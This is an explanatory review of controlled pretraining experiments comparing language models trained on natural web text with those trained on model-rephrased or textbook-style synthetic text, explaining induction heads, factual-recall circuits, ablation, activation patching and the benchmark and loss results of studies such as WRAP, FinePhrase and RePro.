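# Do language models trained on natural and on synthetic text develop the same internal mechanisms? Controlled pretraining comparisons

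## Natural text, synthetic text and the mechanisms being compared

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, when an optimizer adjusts the network's weights over billions or trillions of tokens to raise the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next. Until about 2023, people had written nearly all of the text used in pretraining. Developers now also use large amounts of synthetic text, which another language model has written or rewritten.

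Most results in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained models compute internally, come from models trained on human writing. To test whether these results carry over to models trained on synthetic text, researchers can train two models with the same architecture, optimizer settings and number of training operations (matched compute). One learns from text that people wrote and the other from text that a model wrote, and the researchers then check whether the same mechanisms form in both.

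To compare the mechanisms that models learn from natural and synthetic text, we need to specify how the texts differ and define each mechanism in a way that can be measured. Benchmark scores are not enough, because two models can reach the same score through different mechanisms. Their scores can also differ when their mechanisms are the same, because one model was trained on more facts.

### Three kinds of training text

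Natural text is written by people and usually taken from web crawls. Rephrased text is written by a language model that rewrites an existing document in another style while trying to keep the content. Textbook-style text is also written by a language model, but from a topic or an outline instead of a source document. Both of these are synthetic, and the model that writes them is called the generator model. Here is an invented passage in all three forms.

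| Kind of text | Starting point | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A resident posts on a local forum | so the Harrow Street bridge is shut AGAIN, third time since march. council says the lifting gear on the Harrow Street bridge is from 1931 and nobody makes the parts. if you need to get to Pellworth take the ring road |
| Rephrased | The generator model gets the post and an instruction to rewrite it as an encyclopedia entry | The Harrow Street bridge, on the road to Pellworth, has closed three times since March. According to the council, its lifting gear dates from 1931 and no manufacturer still produces the parts. Drivers can use the ring road instead. |
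| Textbook-style | The generator model gets the topic "lifting bridges" and a school readership | A lifting bridge has a deck that rises so that boats can pass. A counterweight balances most of the deck's weight. The motor therefore needs to supply only a small extra force, even when the deck is heavy. |

The rewrite keeps the bridge, the year and the detour, but loses the irritation and the missing capitals. It also names the Harrow Street bridge only once, while the post names it twice. The textbook passage is clean prose about counterweights, and a model can't learn from it how old the gear on Harrow Street is. An experiment that compares a natural arm with a rephrased arm (an arm is one training condition) therefore varies mostly the wording, whereas using a textbook-style arm instead would change the content too. If the textbook-style arm recalled facts differently, we couldn't tell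 from the result alone whether style or content was responsible.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling text that a model writes from scratch "generator-driven" and rewritten documents "source rephrasing". The generator-driven approach started with TinyStories in 2023, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 that were enough to train very small models. Microsoft's Phi models followed, as did Cosmopedia, an open corpus of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. Rephrasing at pretraining scale came in 2024 with WRAP, in which smaller models rewrite web pages. DatologyAI argues that writing from scratch requires an expensive generator and passes on that generator's gaps and errors, whereas rewriting draws on the breadth of the web. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in this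 argument, but that doesn't affect the distinction itself.

Rephrasing aims to express the same content in other words, but the output never quite does this, and it can differ considerably in length from the original. In one experiment in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a generator model rewrote web documents as Wikipedia-style articles. The articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source corpus. The experiment capped each rewrite at 1,024 tokens, so some of the shortening may come from the cap rather than the encyclopedic style.

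Some corpora partly fit both definitions. SYNTH, the corpus behind *It's All Training* (2026) from the French company Pleias, takes its facts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles but replaces the original text with questions, reasoning traces and answers that models wrote about each passage. Natural text is also hard to define strictly, because developers often use language models to filter it and recent crawls contain model-written text.

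### How much synthetic text developers train on

Developers haven't agreed on a figure for the synthetic share of current pretraining data, and the numbers they publish measure different things. DatologyAI called rephrasing the dominant approach in 2025 and listed Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported substantial use of it or gains from it. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA took web documents of medium-high quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to rewrite them with five prompts, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only its highest-quality web documents.

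The later Nemotron models extend the practice to other formats. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generated question-and-answer text for pretraining, seeded with the training portions of public datasets. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it machine-translated English documents into twelve Indic languages. It then drew 10 percent of a further 100-billion-token run from a mix of synthetic and natural Indic text.

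The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports the most synthetic tokens. DatologyAI, which curated the data, generated more than 8 trillion, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. The 8 trillion counts tokens generated, which may not equal the number used in training, so the model's synthetic share can't be calculated as 8/20, or 40 percent. In *Motif 3* (2026), about 70 percent of the model's 12.5 trillion tokens come from NVIDIA's released Nemotron data. That data mixes natural and synthetic text, so 70 percent can't be taken as the synthetic share either.

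Pleias trained models of up to 13 billion parameters only on SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. At the other extreme, Microsoft AI pretrained *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on 30 trillion tokens, used no text generated by language models, and tried to remove AI-written material from what it had collected. When it used language models to clean documents, they could keep or delete passages but not add any. The company says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because it believes that imitating another model makes behaviour less steerable and less robust. This claim is about what happens inside models as well as their scores. Comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with a Nemotron model would not test it, because the two differ in architecture, subject mix and much else besides the origin of their text.

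Most developers train on a mix of natural and synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) distinguishes the source documents that a generator rewrites from the "mix-in" documents that enter training unchanged. This distinction matters a good deal for studying mechanisms, because a circuit that forms during training on a mix may result entirely from the natural text.

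### Attention, feed-forward layers and the induction circuit

The models in question are transformers. A transformer holds a vector for each token position, and each layer adds something to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward part. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at position $t$ assigns a weight $A_{t,s}$ to its own position and to every earlier position $s$, the weights sum to one, and the head brings over a correspondingly weighted mix of what those positions hold. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After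 the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and from these come the probabilities. Since every component contributes by addition, researchers can estimate how much a single head pushed a single logit up or down.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The induction circuit, one of the best understood, continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. After a sequence A B ... A, it makes B more probable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two attention heads in different layers.

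A text might contain the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley" and, some words later, "Mr", "D" again. The first head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward, so the vector at "urs" records that "D" came before it. At the second "D", the other head, called the induction head, attends to positions where the recorded preceding token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "urs", and its output raises the logit for "urs" as the next token. The first head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, which is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' report of such heads in two-layer models of this type but not in one-layer models.

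This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. The circuit applies a general rule rather than storing the fact that "urs" tends to follow "D", so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens repeated in the same order. A head qualifies if it shows prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token) and copying (its output raises the logit of the token it attends to). Random sequences also suit a comparison of training texts because they resemble neither forum posts nor encyclopedia entries, so neither arm benefits from familiar phrases.

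The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Let a block of $L$ different random tokens appear twice in a row, so that positions $L+1$ to $2L$ repeat positions 1 to $L$. For a position $t$ in the second copy, the previous occurrence of the same token is at $t-L$ and the token after that is at $t-L+1$. The score is the average attention that the head gives to those positions:

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=L+1}^{2L} A_{t,\;t-L+1}$$

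Repeating a block of three tokens gives the sequence K P W K P W. At the second K (position 4), the target is the P at position 2. At the second P the target is the first W, and at the second W it is the K at position 4. If a head gives these targets weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would give them 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, for a score of about 0.21. This baseline shrinks as the block grows, to about 0.014 for 50 tokens, so a high score is hard to get by accident with blocks of realistic length. The score covers only attention, and copying needs its own check because a head could attend to the right place and write nothing useful.

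Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form early and within a short period. During the same period, the models become much better at using context, which the team measured as the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They propose that induction heads may account for most of this ability. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models and as correlational for large ones. Whether or not the proposal is right, the sharp onset is useful because experimenters can test whether it comes earlier or later when the training text changes.

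### How a model recalls a fact

An induction head takes its answer from the prompt, but to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a model has to find "France" in its own weights. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) summarises the standard two-stage account of how this happens, then adds to it.

First, early feed-forward layers enrich the subject. At the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", they retrieve many stored associations, including France, Paris, iron and Gustave, and add them to the vector there. They cannot select the relevant one because information in these transformers flows only from earlier positions to later ones, and the words "is in the country of" come after the subject. In the second stage, later attention heads at the final token attend back to the enriched subject and carry the requested attribute forward, which raises the logit for "France".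 Chughtai and colleagues credit the enrichment finding to Meng and colleagues and a proposed algorithm for the selective extraction to Geva and colleagues.

Their own experiments, mostly on Pythia-2.8b, show that extraction, the second stage, is less selective than the account suggests, and that several crude contributions add up to the right answer. Some heads attend mainly to the subject and extract the same attribute whatever the prompt asks. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others attend mainly to the relation and promote many countries at once, Pakistan and China along with France, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and later feed-forward layers further promote the candidates that fit the relation.

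An example with invented numbers shows why adding the heads' contributions works. Suppose the subject heads add 2 points each to "France" and "Paris", and the relation heads add 1.5 points each to "France", "China" and "Pakistan". The answer, "France", gets the highest total, with 3.5 points against 2 for "Paris" and 1.5 for each of the other countries. Either group of heads alone would leave "France" tied with at least one other word.

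A correct answer therefore identifies the mechanism only loosely. Two models trained on different texts might both produce "France", one relying mostly on subject heads and the other more on relation heads. How to interpret a difference between the models also depends on whether the task is induction or factual recall. The induction rule is the same for all tokens, so the training text has to supply repeating patterns. Factual recall also requires the particular facts, so a model won't learn where the Eiffel Tower is from a corpus that never mentions it.

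### Ablation and activation patching

Attention patterns and logit contributions suggest what a component does. To test the suggestion, researchers intervene on the component while the model runs.

Ablation means disabling a component and measuring how much the behaviour degrades. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Rai and colleagues point out that a zero vector may be unlike anything the rest of the network received in training, so performance can fall because the input is unusual, even if the component doesn't matter. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a different but comparable prompt, reduces this problem. The choice of replacement matters when comparing two separately trained models, because if zeros are more unusual for one model than for the other, that model will appear to depend more on the ablated component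 even when it does not.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Rai and colleagues describe it with two prompts:

1. In the clean run the model gets "The capital city of France is", answers "Paris", and the researcher saves the output of every component.
2. In the corrupt run it gets "The capital city of Italy is" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patch run it gets the Italy prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the saved value from the France prompt.

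If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched component carries information that is at least partly sufficient to produce it. The reverse patch, from the Italy run into the France run, tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for example when two heads do the same job, so that either may be enough to restore the answer but neither is necessary for it. Rai and colleagues generally recommend measuring the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", since components that merely favour city names of any kind don't affect this difference.

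In a patching experiment, both runs belong to the same model. Researchers cannot simply copy a vector from a model trained on natural text into one trained on rephrased text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main vector stream of a transformer has no preferred set of axes, so two training runs may encode the same information along different directions. Researchers can instead run the same patching experiment inside each model and compare the sizes of the effects and the layers in which they occur.

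### The universality hypothesis

The main reason to make this comparison is the universality hypothesis, which goes back to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020. It holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. Rai and colleagues explain that much interpretability research uses small or toy models, and that its results should transfer to models nobody has examined if circuits are universal. Otherwise, researchers will have to start again with each new model, which would take considerable work.

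Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too. They consider the weak form better supported and name training data among the factors that affect how far models converge. The evidence on both sides bears on what should count as "the same mechanism", a question taken up later. For the induction circuit, weak universality would mean that models trained on natural and on synthetic text both develop heads that match prefixes and copy, perhaps in different layers and directions. Strong universality would also require the vectors themselves to correspond, at least after a suitable rotation.

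Changing only the training text tests how similar the data must be for models to develop the same mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia, GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which predate large-scale rephrasing of the web. If a rephrased corpus yields the same circuits, there is good reason to think findings from those models apply to newer ones as well. If it does not, the findings describe models trained on a kind of text that developers are partly moving away from.

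The universality hypothesis is hard to refute because "similar" has no agreed measure. If a model trained on textbook-style text fails to develop the usual recall mechanism, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the textbook-style and natural corpora were never similar, since they contain different facts. That reply is much weaker for rephrased text, where every document has a natural counterpart with roughly the same content, so rephrased text is the better test. It is still imperfect, because a rewrite that halves a document's length and removes its repetitions may have changed the property that an induction head depends on.

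## Whole-corpus comparisons scored by loss and benchmarks

The simplest way to compare natural and synthetic text is to score the models trained on each, either by their loss on text they did not train on or by benchmarks, which measure how often they answer test questions correctly. Neither score describes a model's attention heads or recall circuits. The experiments are still useful for studying mechanisms because they show which corpora produce models of similar ability, and how many properties of a text change at once when a model rewrites it.

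### WRAP and the first speed-up

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP) in *Rephrasing the Web*. They started from C4, a cleaned web crawl of about 170 billion tokens, and prompted Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite passages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because Mistral-7B often lost information when rewriting longer ones. They trained new models on equal parts rewritten and original text so that the models would still learn to handle typos and messy formatting.

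One of their comparisons keeps the amount of distinct text roughly constant. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on half of C4 plus question-and-answer rewrites of that half averaged 49.4 percent on eight tests of general understanding and 45.5 percent on five tests of specialised knowledge. A model trained on all of C4 averaged 47.3 and 43.5 percent, so the rewrites helped more than the other half of C4 did.

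Maini and colleagues estimate the overall speed-up at about three times. They also tested prediction on the Pile, a collection of text from sources such as books, court opinions and research papers. The abstract gives an average improvement of more than 10 percent in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), but the main text gives about 50 percent, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

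Maini and colleagues also trained models on the rewrites alone, without the original pages. The general-understanding average fell from 46.7 to 45.8 percent with Wikipedia-style rewrites and only from 48.4 to 48.2 percent with question-and-answer rewrites, but the models trained only on rewrites predicted many parts of the Pile much worse. The team thinks this is because rewrites are very clean and lack the special characters, tags and styles found in real documents. Much of WRAP's advantage therefore depended on training on both versions of a page.

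### A thousand models on natural, rephrased and textbook-style text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the three kinds of text by training more than 1,000 models. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens, which took over 100,000 GPU hours. They all used the same Llama 3 design, tokenizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule, so models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens used equal compute and differed only in their training text.

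The natural arm is English text from Common Crawl that nobody had filtered for quality. Mistral-7B wrote all the synthetic text for the main experiments:

- For Wikipedia-style rephrasing, it rewrote web documents as full articles, which averaged about 550 tokens.
- For question-and-answer rephrasing, it turned each document into a list of questions with answers, also about 550 tokens long.
- For textbook-style text, it drafted a ten-chapter outline from a web document and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The team varied the intended reader from school pupils to experts.

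One sample outline is for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, and its final chapter covers the team's future. The topic came from a web page, but the generator model wrote the chapters without access to that page, so it had to supply many of the facts itself.

Kang and colleagues used each synthetic corpus alone and in two mixes with natural text, where it made up 67 or 33 percent of the data. A purely natural arm brought the total to ten. They scored every arm by loss on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on 14 sources from the Pile, leaving out code and mathematics.

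To compare whole training runs, they fitted a curve to each arm. For models with 1 billion parameters the curve is

$$\hat{L}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as $D$ grows. $E$ is a floor that more data cannot lower. A second curve has the same form but uses the number of parameters, $N$, at a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens. A joint formula covers both:

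$$\hat{L}(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The curves predict loss accurately within the range of the experiments. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss of 200-billion-token runs with an average error of 0.41 percent. Curves fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the loss of 3-billion-parameter models with an error of 0.30 percent.

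A speed-up here is the ratio of the tokens two arms need to reach the same loss. Suppose, with invented constants and $D$ in billions of tokens, that a natural arm's loss follows $2.50 + 1/\sqrt{D}$ and a mixed arm's follows $2.45 + 0.6/\sqrt{D}$. The natural arm needs 100 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.60 and the mixed arm needs 16 billion, a speed-up of about six. To reach 2.55, they need 400 billion and 36 billion, a speed-up of about eleven. After 100 billion tokens each, however, their losses are 2.60 and 2.51, which differ by less than 4 percent. Because loss curves flatten out, a small difference in loss can mean a large speed-up, and the speed-up grows with the token budget if the mixed arm's loss levels off at a lower value.

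Kang and colleagues found that training only on rephrased text, in either style, was no faster than training on the natural crawl. Replacing a third of the crawl with rephrased text did help, and at the larger budgets it let models reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with the crawl alone. Raising the rephrased share from 33 to 67 percent made little difference.

Training on textbook-style text alone gave clearly higher loss than training on natural text, especially with little data. A mix with 67 percent textbook-style text also stayed at a higher loss than natural text, but a mix with 33 percent reached a lower loss after about 20 billion tokens in models with 1 billion parameters.

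At 50 billion tokens, the fitted curves predict that models trained on pure rephrased text will fall behind natural ones as size increases, and that the mix with 33 percent textbook-style text will lose its lead. These are extrapolations to 400 billion parameters from models of at most 3 billion, and to 8 trillion tokens from runs of at most 100 billion. The pure rephrased runs stop at 100 billion tokens because the team had generated no more rephrased text.

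If pure natural and pure rephrased text bring a 1-billion-parameter model to about the same loss with the same number of tokens, researchers can compare the circuits of two such models without one being a generally better predictor. That may make this the most useful result for a study of mechanisms. The mixed arm learns faster but is a worse choice for this comparison, since two-thirds of its text is natural.

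### The best ratio and model collapse

To find the best share of synthetic text, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters. For Wikipedia-style text, a share of around 30 percent was consistently best. For question-and-answer text, the best share fell from about 50 percent in small runs towards 30 percent in larger ones. For textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale. The 30 percent figure is approximate because the shares listed for this search include none between 20 and 50 percent. The nearest mix in the main experiments is 33 percent.

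These results also bear on model collapse, a predicted decline in quality when models train on other models' output. The usual explanation is that generated text over-represents common patterns, so rare words and facts gradually disappear. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which as little as 1 percent synthetic text harmed a small model trained on simple stories. In their own runs, rephrased text caused no such decline at any scale they tried, but they consider the high loss from training on textbook-style text largely consistent with collapse.

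That last interpretation is open to doubt. The mix with 33 percent textbook-style text beat natural text at larger budgets, and the joint formula gives even pure textbook-style text a lower floor than natural text. The higher loss of pure textbook-style text in the actual runs could reflect a narrower range of styles and topics. The experiment also covers only one generation of a model learning from another model's output, so it does not test what happens when the process repeats.

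### Comparisons with filtered natural text

The unfiltered crawl is a weak baseline, because developers rarely train on web pages without first removing the worst ones. Other teams have compared rephrased text with more carefully chosen natural text, with more mixed results.

Hugging Face released FinePhrase, an open corpus of rephrased web pages, with *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* The experiments behind it trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, by default half rephrased and half natural. Training on the main natural baseline, a filtered web corpus called DCLM, gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 benchmarks rescaled to a maximum of 100. Training only on pages from the web corpus FineWeb that a classifier had rated highly for educational value gave 11.82.

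Rewriting these FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and mixing the rewrites with the originals raised the score to 13.14, which is better than the original pages alone but slightly below DCLM. Formats that reorganise a page scored higher, with mathematical word problems at 15.31, tables at 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions at 14.45 and tutorials at 14.30. With a different generator model, the table format reached 17.18 in the final corpus.

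Most formats again scored lower without natural text. Tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32, though word problems hardly changed (15.31 to 15.20). The team also trained 72 models to measure seed variation, the differences between models that share their data and settings but start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. This variation ranged from 0.16 to 0.49 points, while adding synthetic text raised scores by about 5 points. Seed variation therefore doesn't explain the large gains, but the 0.63-point gap between Wikipedia-style rewriting and DCLM is not much larger than seed variation.

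*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) compares natural text alone with equal mixtures of natural and rephrased text. The natural text consists of the pages in a web corpus that a quality classifier rated highest. Besides WRAP's Wikipedia-style rephrasing, the paper tests its own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small generator model to write better text while staying close to the source's meaning, structure and length. The table gives the average score on 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. The last column is for RePro's 1-billion-parameter generator.

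| Size of the trained model | Filtered natural text only | With WRAP rewrites | With RePro rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.367 |

WRAP's small advantage at 400 million parameters becomes a clear disadvantage at 2.8 billion. Kang and colleagues also predict from their curves that rephrased text becomes less useful as models grow, though the two studies use different baselines and scores. RePro keeps an advantage at every size, but its relative gain shrinks from 14.5 to 3.7 percent.

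Part of RePro's advantage may come from having less repeated text. At the two smaller sizes, every model trained on 28.8 billion tokens, but the natural-text models made four passes over 7.2 billion distinct tokens, while the mixed-text models made two passes over 14.4 billion. Avoiding repetition would matter less to a developer with plenty of good pages.

BeyondWeb, the rephrasing method presented in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, shows the largest gains. DatologyAI developed it as part of the curation platform it sells. Models trained on a mix of 60 percent natural text and 40 percent BeyondWeb text outscored models trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, at every size. Average scores on 14 benchmarks were 57.4 percent versus 50.7 percent with 1 billion parameters, 60.8 versus 53.5 with 3 billion, and 63.7 versus 56.6 with 8 billion. The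 8-billion-parameter model reached its RedPajama counterpart's score 7.7 times faster.

The baseline makes these numbers hard to interpret. DatologyAI produced BeyondWeb text by rewriting a high-quality selection from DCLM, but the natural arm contains no such selection. The BeyondWeb arm therefore benefits from both better source pages and rewriting, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. DatologyAI's version of WRAP is easier to interpret because its source and baseline are both RedPajama. In that comparison, question-and-answer rewriting added 1.8 points at all three sizes, about a quarter of BeyondWeb's lead.

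### What changes when a model rewrites a page

Kang and colleagues show a web page selling a Porsche 911 intercooler and its rewrites. The original page gives the product's name three times, includes menu words such as "Home" and "More Views", and lists twelve model years individually. The Wikipedia-style version drops the menu words, turns the years into a range and puts everything into full sentences. The question-and-answer version includes a question about the stock unit's cooling area, with the nonsensical answer "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

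Rewriting changes noise, style, length, vocabulary and sometimes facts all at once, so a better score could come from any of these changes. Kang and colleagues liken Wikipedia-style rephrasing to aggressive filtering, but they did not train a model on filtered natural text for comparison. Filtering out bad pages might therefore produce some of their 5- to 10-fold speed-up without any rephrasing.

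Yu and Xiong's results suggest that this share could be large. They compared 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on the 7.2 billion best-rated natural tokens with models trained on a set twice as large that included lower-rated text. The smaller set scored 0.286 and the larger one 0.271, even though training on the smaller set involved more repetition. The difference of about 0.015 is slightly larger than the biggest gain from RePro's rewrites at this model size.

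Maini and colleagues compared the style of samples of about 1,000 documents using the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. C4 scored at grade 7 to 8, Wikipedia-style rewrites at grade 10 and question-and-answer rewrites at grade 6. Wikipedia-style sentences also have deeper grammatical trees and more distance between related words than C4 sentences, while question-and-answer sentences are simpler than those in C4.

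The two styles thus shift reading difficulty in opposite directions from the same source, yet Kang and colleagues found that both speed up training when mixed with natural text. Reading difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation for the speed-up. The difference between the styles also means that a study of mechanisms can't treat "rephrased text" as a single condition. The question-and-answer corpus has an unusually low ratio of distinct words to total words because it repeats the labels "Question" and "Answer", and induction heads work on repeated tokens.

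Vocabulary doesn't explain the gains either. Kang and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the training and test texts and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions, which is zero when they are identical. Rephrased and textbook-style text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the natural crawl. The crawl's token frequencies were also closest to those of the test texts, but it didn't produce the best models.

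Higher information density may improve scores. DatologyAI tested this with models of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The baseline model, trained on two passes through 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text, scored 45.5 percent. Replacing the second pass with plain summaries of web text raised the score to 46.7 percent. Textbook-style text from Cosmopedia, which came from a much larger generator model, gave 47.1 percent. Simple summaries therefore produced most of the gain from textbook-style text, though BeyondWeb reached 50.4 percent in the same setting.

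The company also changed the style of its natural text without rewriting it, by increasing the share of conversational pages from under 4 percent to 50 percent. Accuracy on benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt rose from 43.2 to 44.1 percent. This gain of 0.9 points gives some idea of what a closer match in style can do alone, and it is much smaller than the gains from rewriting in the company's other experiments.

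To separate rewriting from the quality of the source, DatologyAI kept 10 billion tokens of high-quality natural text in every arm and varied the other 10 billion:

| The other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low-quality natural pages | 45.6% |
| The low-quality pages, rephrased | 48.6% |
| The high-quality pages, rephrased | 49.2% |

Rephrasing the low-quality pages added 3.0 points, and starting from better pages added another 0.6. In this setting, filtering out the low-quality pages and training on the good ones twice gave no improvement, with a score of 45.5.

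The FinePhrase experiments suggest the opposite when no good natural text is available. Low-quality FineWeb pages scored 8.83, and mixing them with tutorials rewritten from them raised the score only to 9.63. Unrewritten high-quality pages scored 11.82. Adding tutorials made from low-quality pages to those high-quality pages raised the score to 12.99, but mixing tutorials made from high-quality pages with unrewritten low-quality pages scored higher, at 13.61. Rewriting seems to improve how a page presents its content, but it can't do much for a page with little content.

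Synthetic text can get a high quality score and still be worse training data because it has lost content from the source. Yu and Xiong trained one generator model to maximise a quality score, with no reward for staying close to the source. The score rose quickly, while similarity to the original fell. A 400-million-parameter model trained on a mix that included this generator's output scored 0.195, compared with 0.217 when the generator also had to preserve meaning, structure and length.

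Together, these experiments make it unlikely that rephrasing only does what filtering could do with less compute. They don't show which of the changes matters, and separating them would require more control arms.

### Loss on natural text and the limits of equal scores

The choice of test text affects which arm looks better. If a model assigns probabilities $Q$ to text whose true distribution is $P$, its expected loss is

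$$L = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which is the same for every model. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from that text. A model trained on web pages has an advantage on other web pages because it has learned their typos, menus and odd punctuation as well as their content.

Maini and colleagues considered it unfair to compare the arms by their loss on C4, because training on C4 alone directly minimises that loss, while training on a mix minimises the average loss over C4 and its rewrites. The mixed arm therefore has to do slightly worse on C4, and it did, by less than one point of perplexity. They used the Pile instead, but it isn't neutral either. Kang and colleagues' test set includes two sources of web pages, which resemble the natural arm's training text, and two sources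 of Wikipedia articles, whose English their prompt for rephrased text asks the model to imitate. None of the test text is synthetic, so the arms trained on synthetic text are never tested on text in their own style.

A single formatting habit in the training text can affect a model's loss. In the crawl that Kang and colleagues used, the token for a full stop followed by a blank line is rare, so their natural-text model has high loss on this token in test documents. The model's loss would be lower if the crawl had marked its paragraphs differently, and this difference has little to do with whether the model recalls facts or follows patterns.

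Benchmarks have the opposite bias, because many of them contain questions and much rephrased text consists of questions and answers. FinePhrase's table format, which pairs each table with a question about it, scored 18.72 points higher than DCLM on the reading test SQuAD. On HellaSwag, which tests sensible continuations of everyday scenes, the same format scored 7.66 and DCLM scored 9.25. The FinePhrase team warns against confusing better training data with data that resembles the benchmark.

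The type of score may also explain why the studies disagree about the best mix. Kang and colleagues scored by loss on natural text and found that roughly 30 percent synthetic text was best. In the FinePhrase experiments, which use benchmarks, the best share was between 60 and 80 percent. Other differences could contribute, including the formats and the quality of the natural text, so the type of score is a likely but unproven cause.

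Loss on even a perfectly fair test set would not settle whether two models have the same mechanisms, because it averages over many kinds of token. Suppose one token in ten continues a phrase from earlier in the document, so that an induction head could predict it. Model A has a loss of 1.0 on these tokens and 3.1 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 1.9 on them and 3.0 on the rest. Both average 2.89. In this invented example, a model with strong induction heads has the same loss as one that barely uses them but has a better vocabulary. In a real case on a smaller scale, the natural-text model's loss jumps at the blank-line token while its running average stays steady.

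Benchmark scores are just as ambiguous. Many SQuAD answers are phrases that a model can copy from the passage, so the large gain from table-style text might mean that this text strengthens the attention heads that copy from context. It might equally mean that the heads are unchanged and the model has learned when a question calls for a short answer.

The speed-ups also make the models' circuits harder to compare. If a model trained on mixed data reaches a given loss with a fifth of the tokens, researchers can compare it with the natural-text model either at the same loss or after the same number of tokens. At the same loss, the natural-text model has had five times as many training steps to form or refine a circuit. After the same number of tokens, the mixed-data model has a lower loss, and a stronger circuit might simply reflect its better prediction.

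## How the choice of generator model affects the comparison

Mistral-7B generated every synthetic document in the main experiments by Kang and colleagues. Differences between their natural and synthetic arms could therefore come from the text being synthetic or from something particular to Mistral-7B.

A generator model can affect the trained model in three ways that are separate from its text being synthetic. It can add knowledge or errors that the source text doesn't contain. It can give the text its own style and a narrower vocabulary. It might also pass on traits, such as a preference for one animal over another, through text that never mentions them.

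### Knowledge and errors from outside the source

Suppose a web page lists the Eiffel Tower's opening hours without giving its location. A generator rewrites the page as an encyclopedia entry that begins "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in Paris, France". The model trained on the rewrite gets one more exposure to that fact than the model trained on the original. If the first model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" more reliably, the reason may be this knowledge leakage and not the new wording. Leakage matters less for induction heads, which are tested on random tokens.

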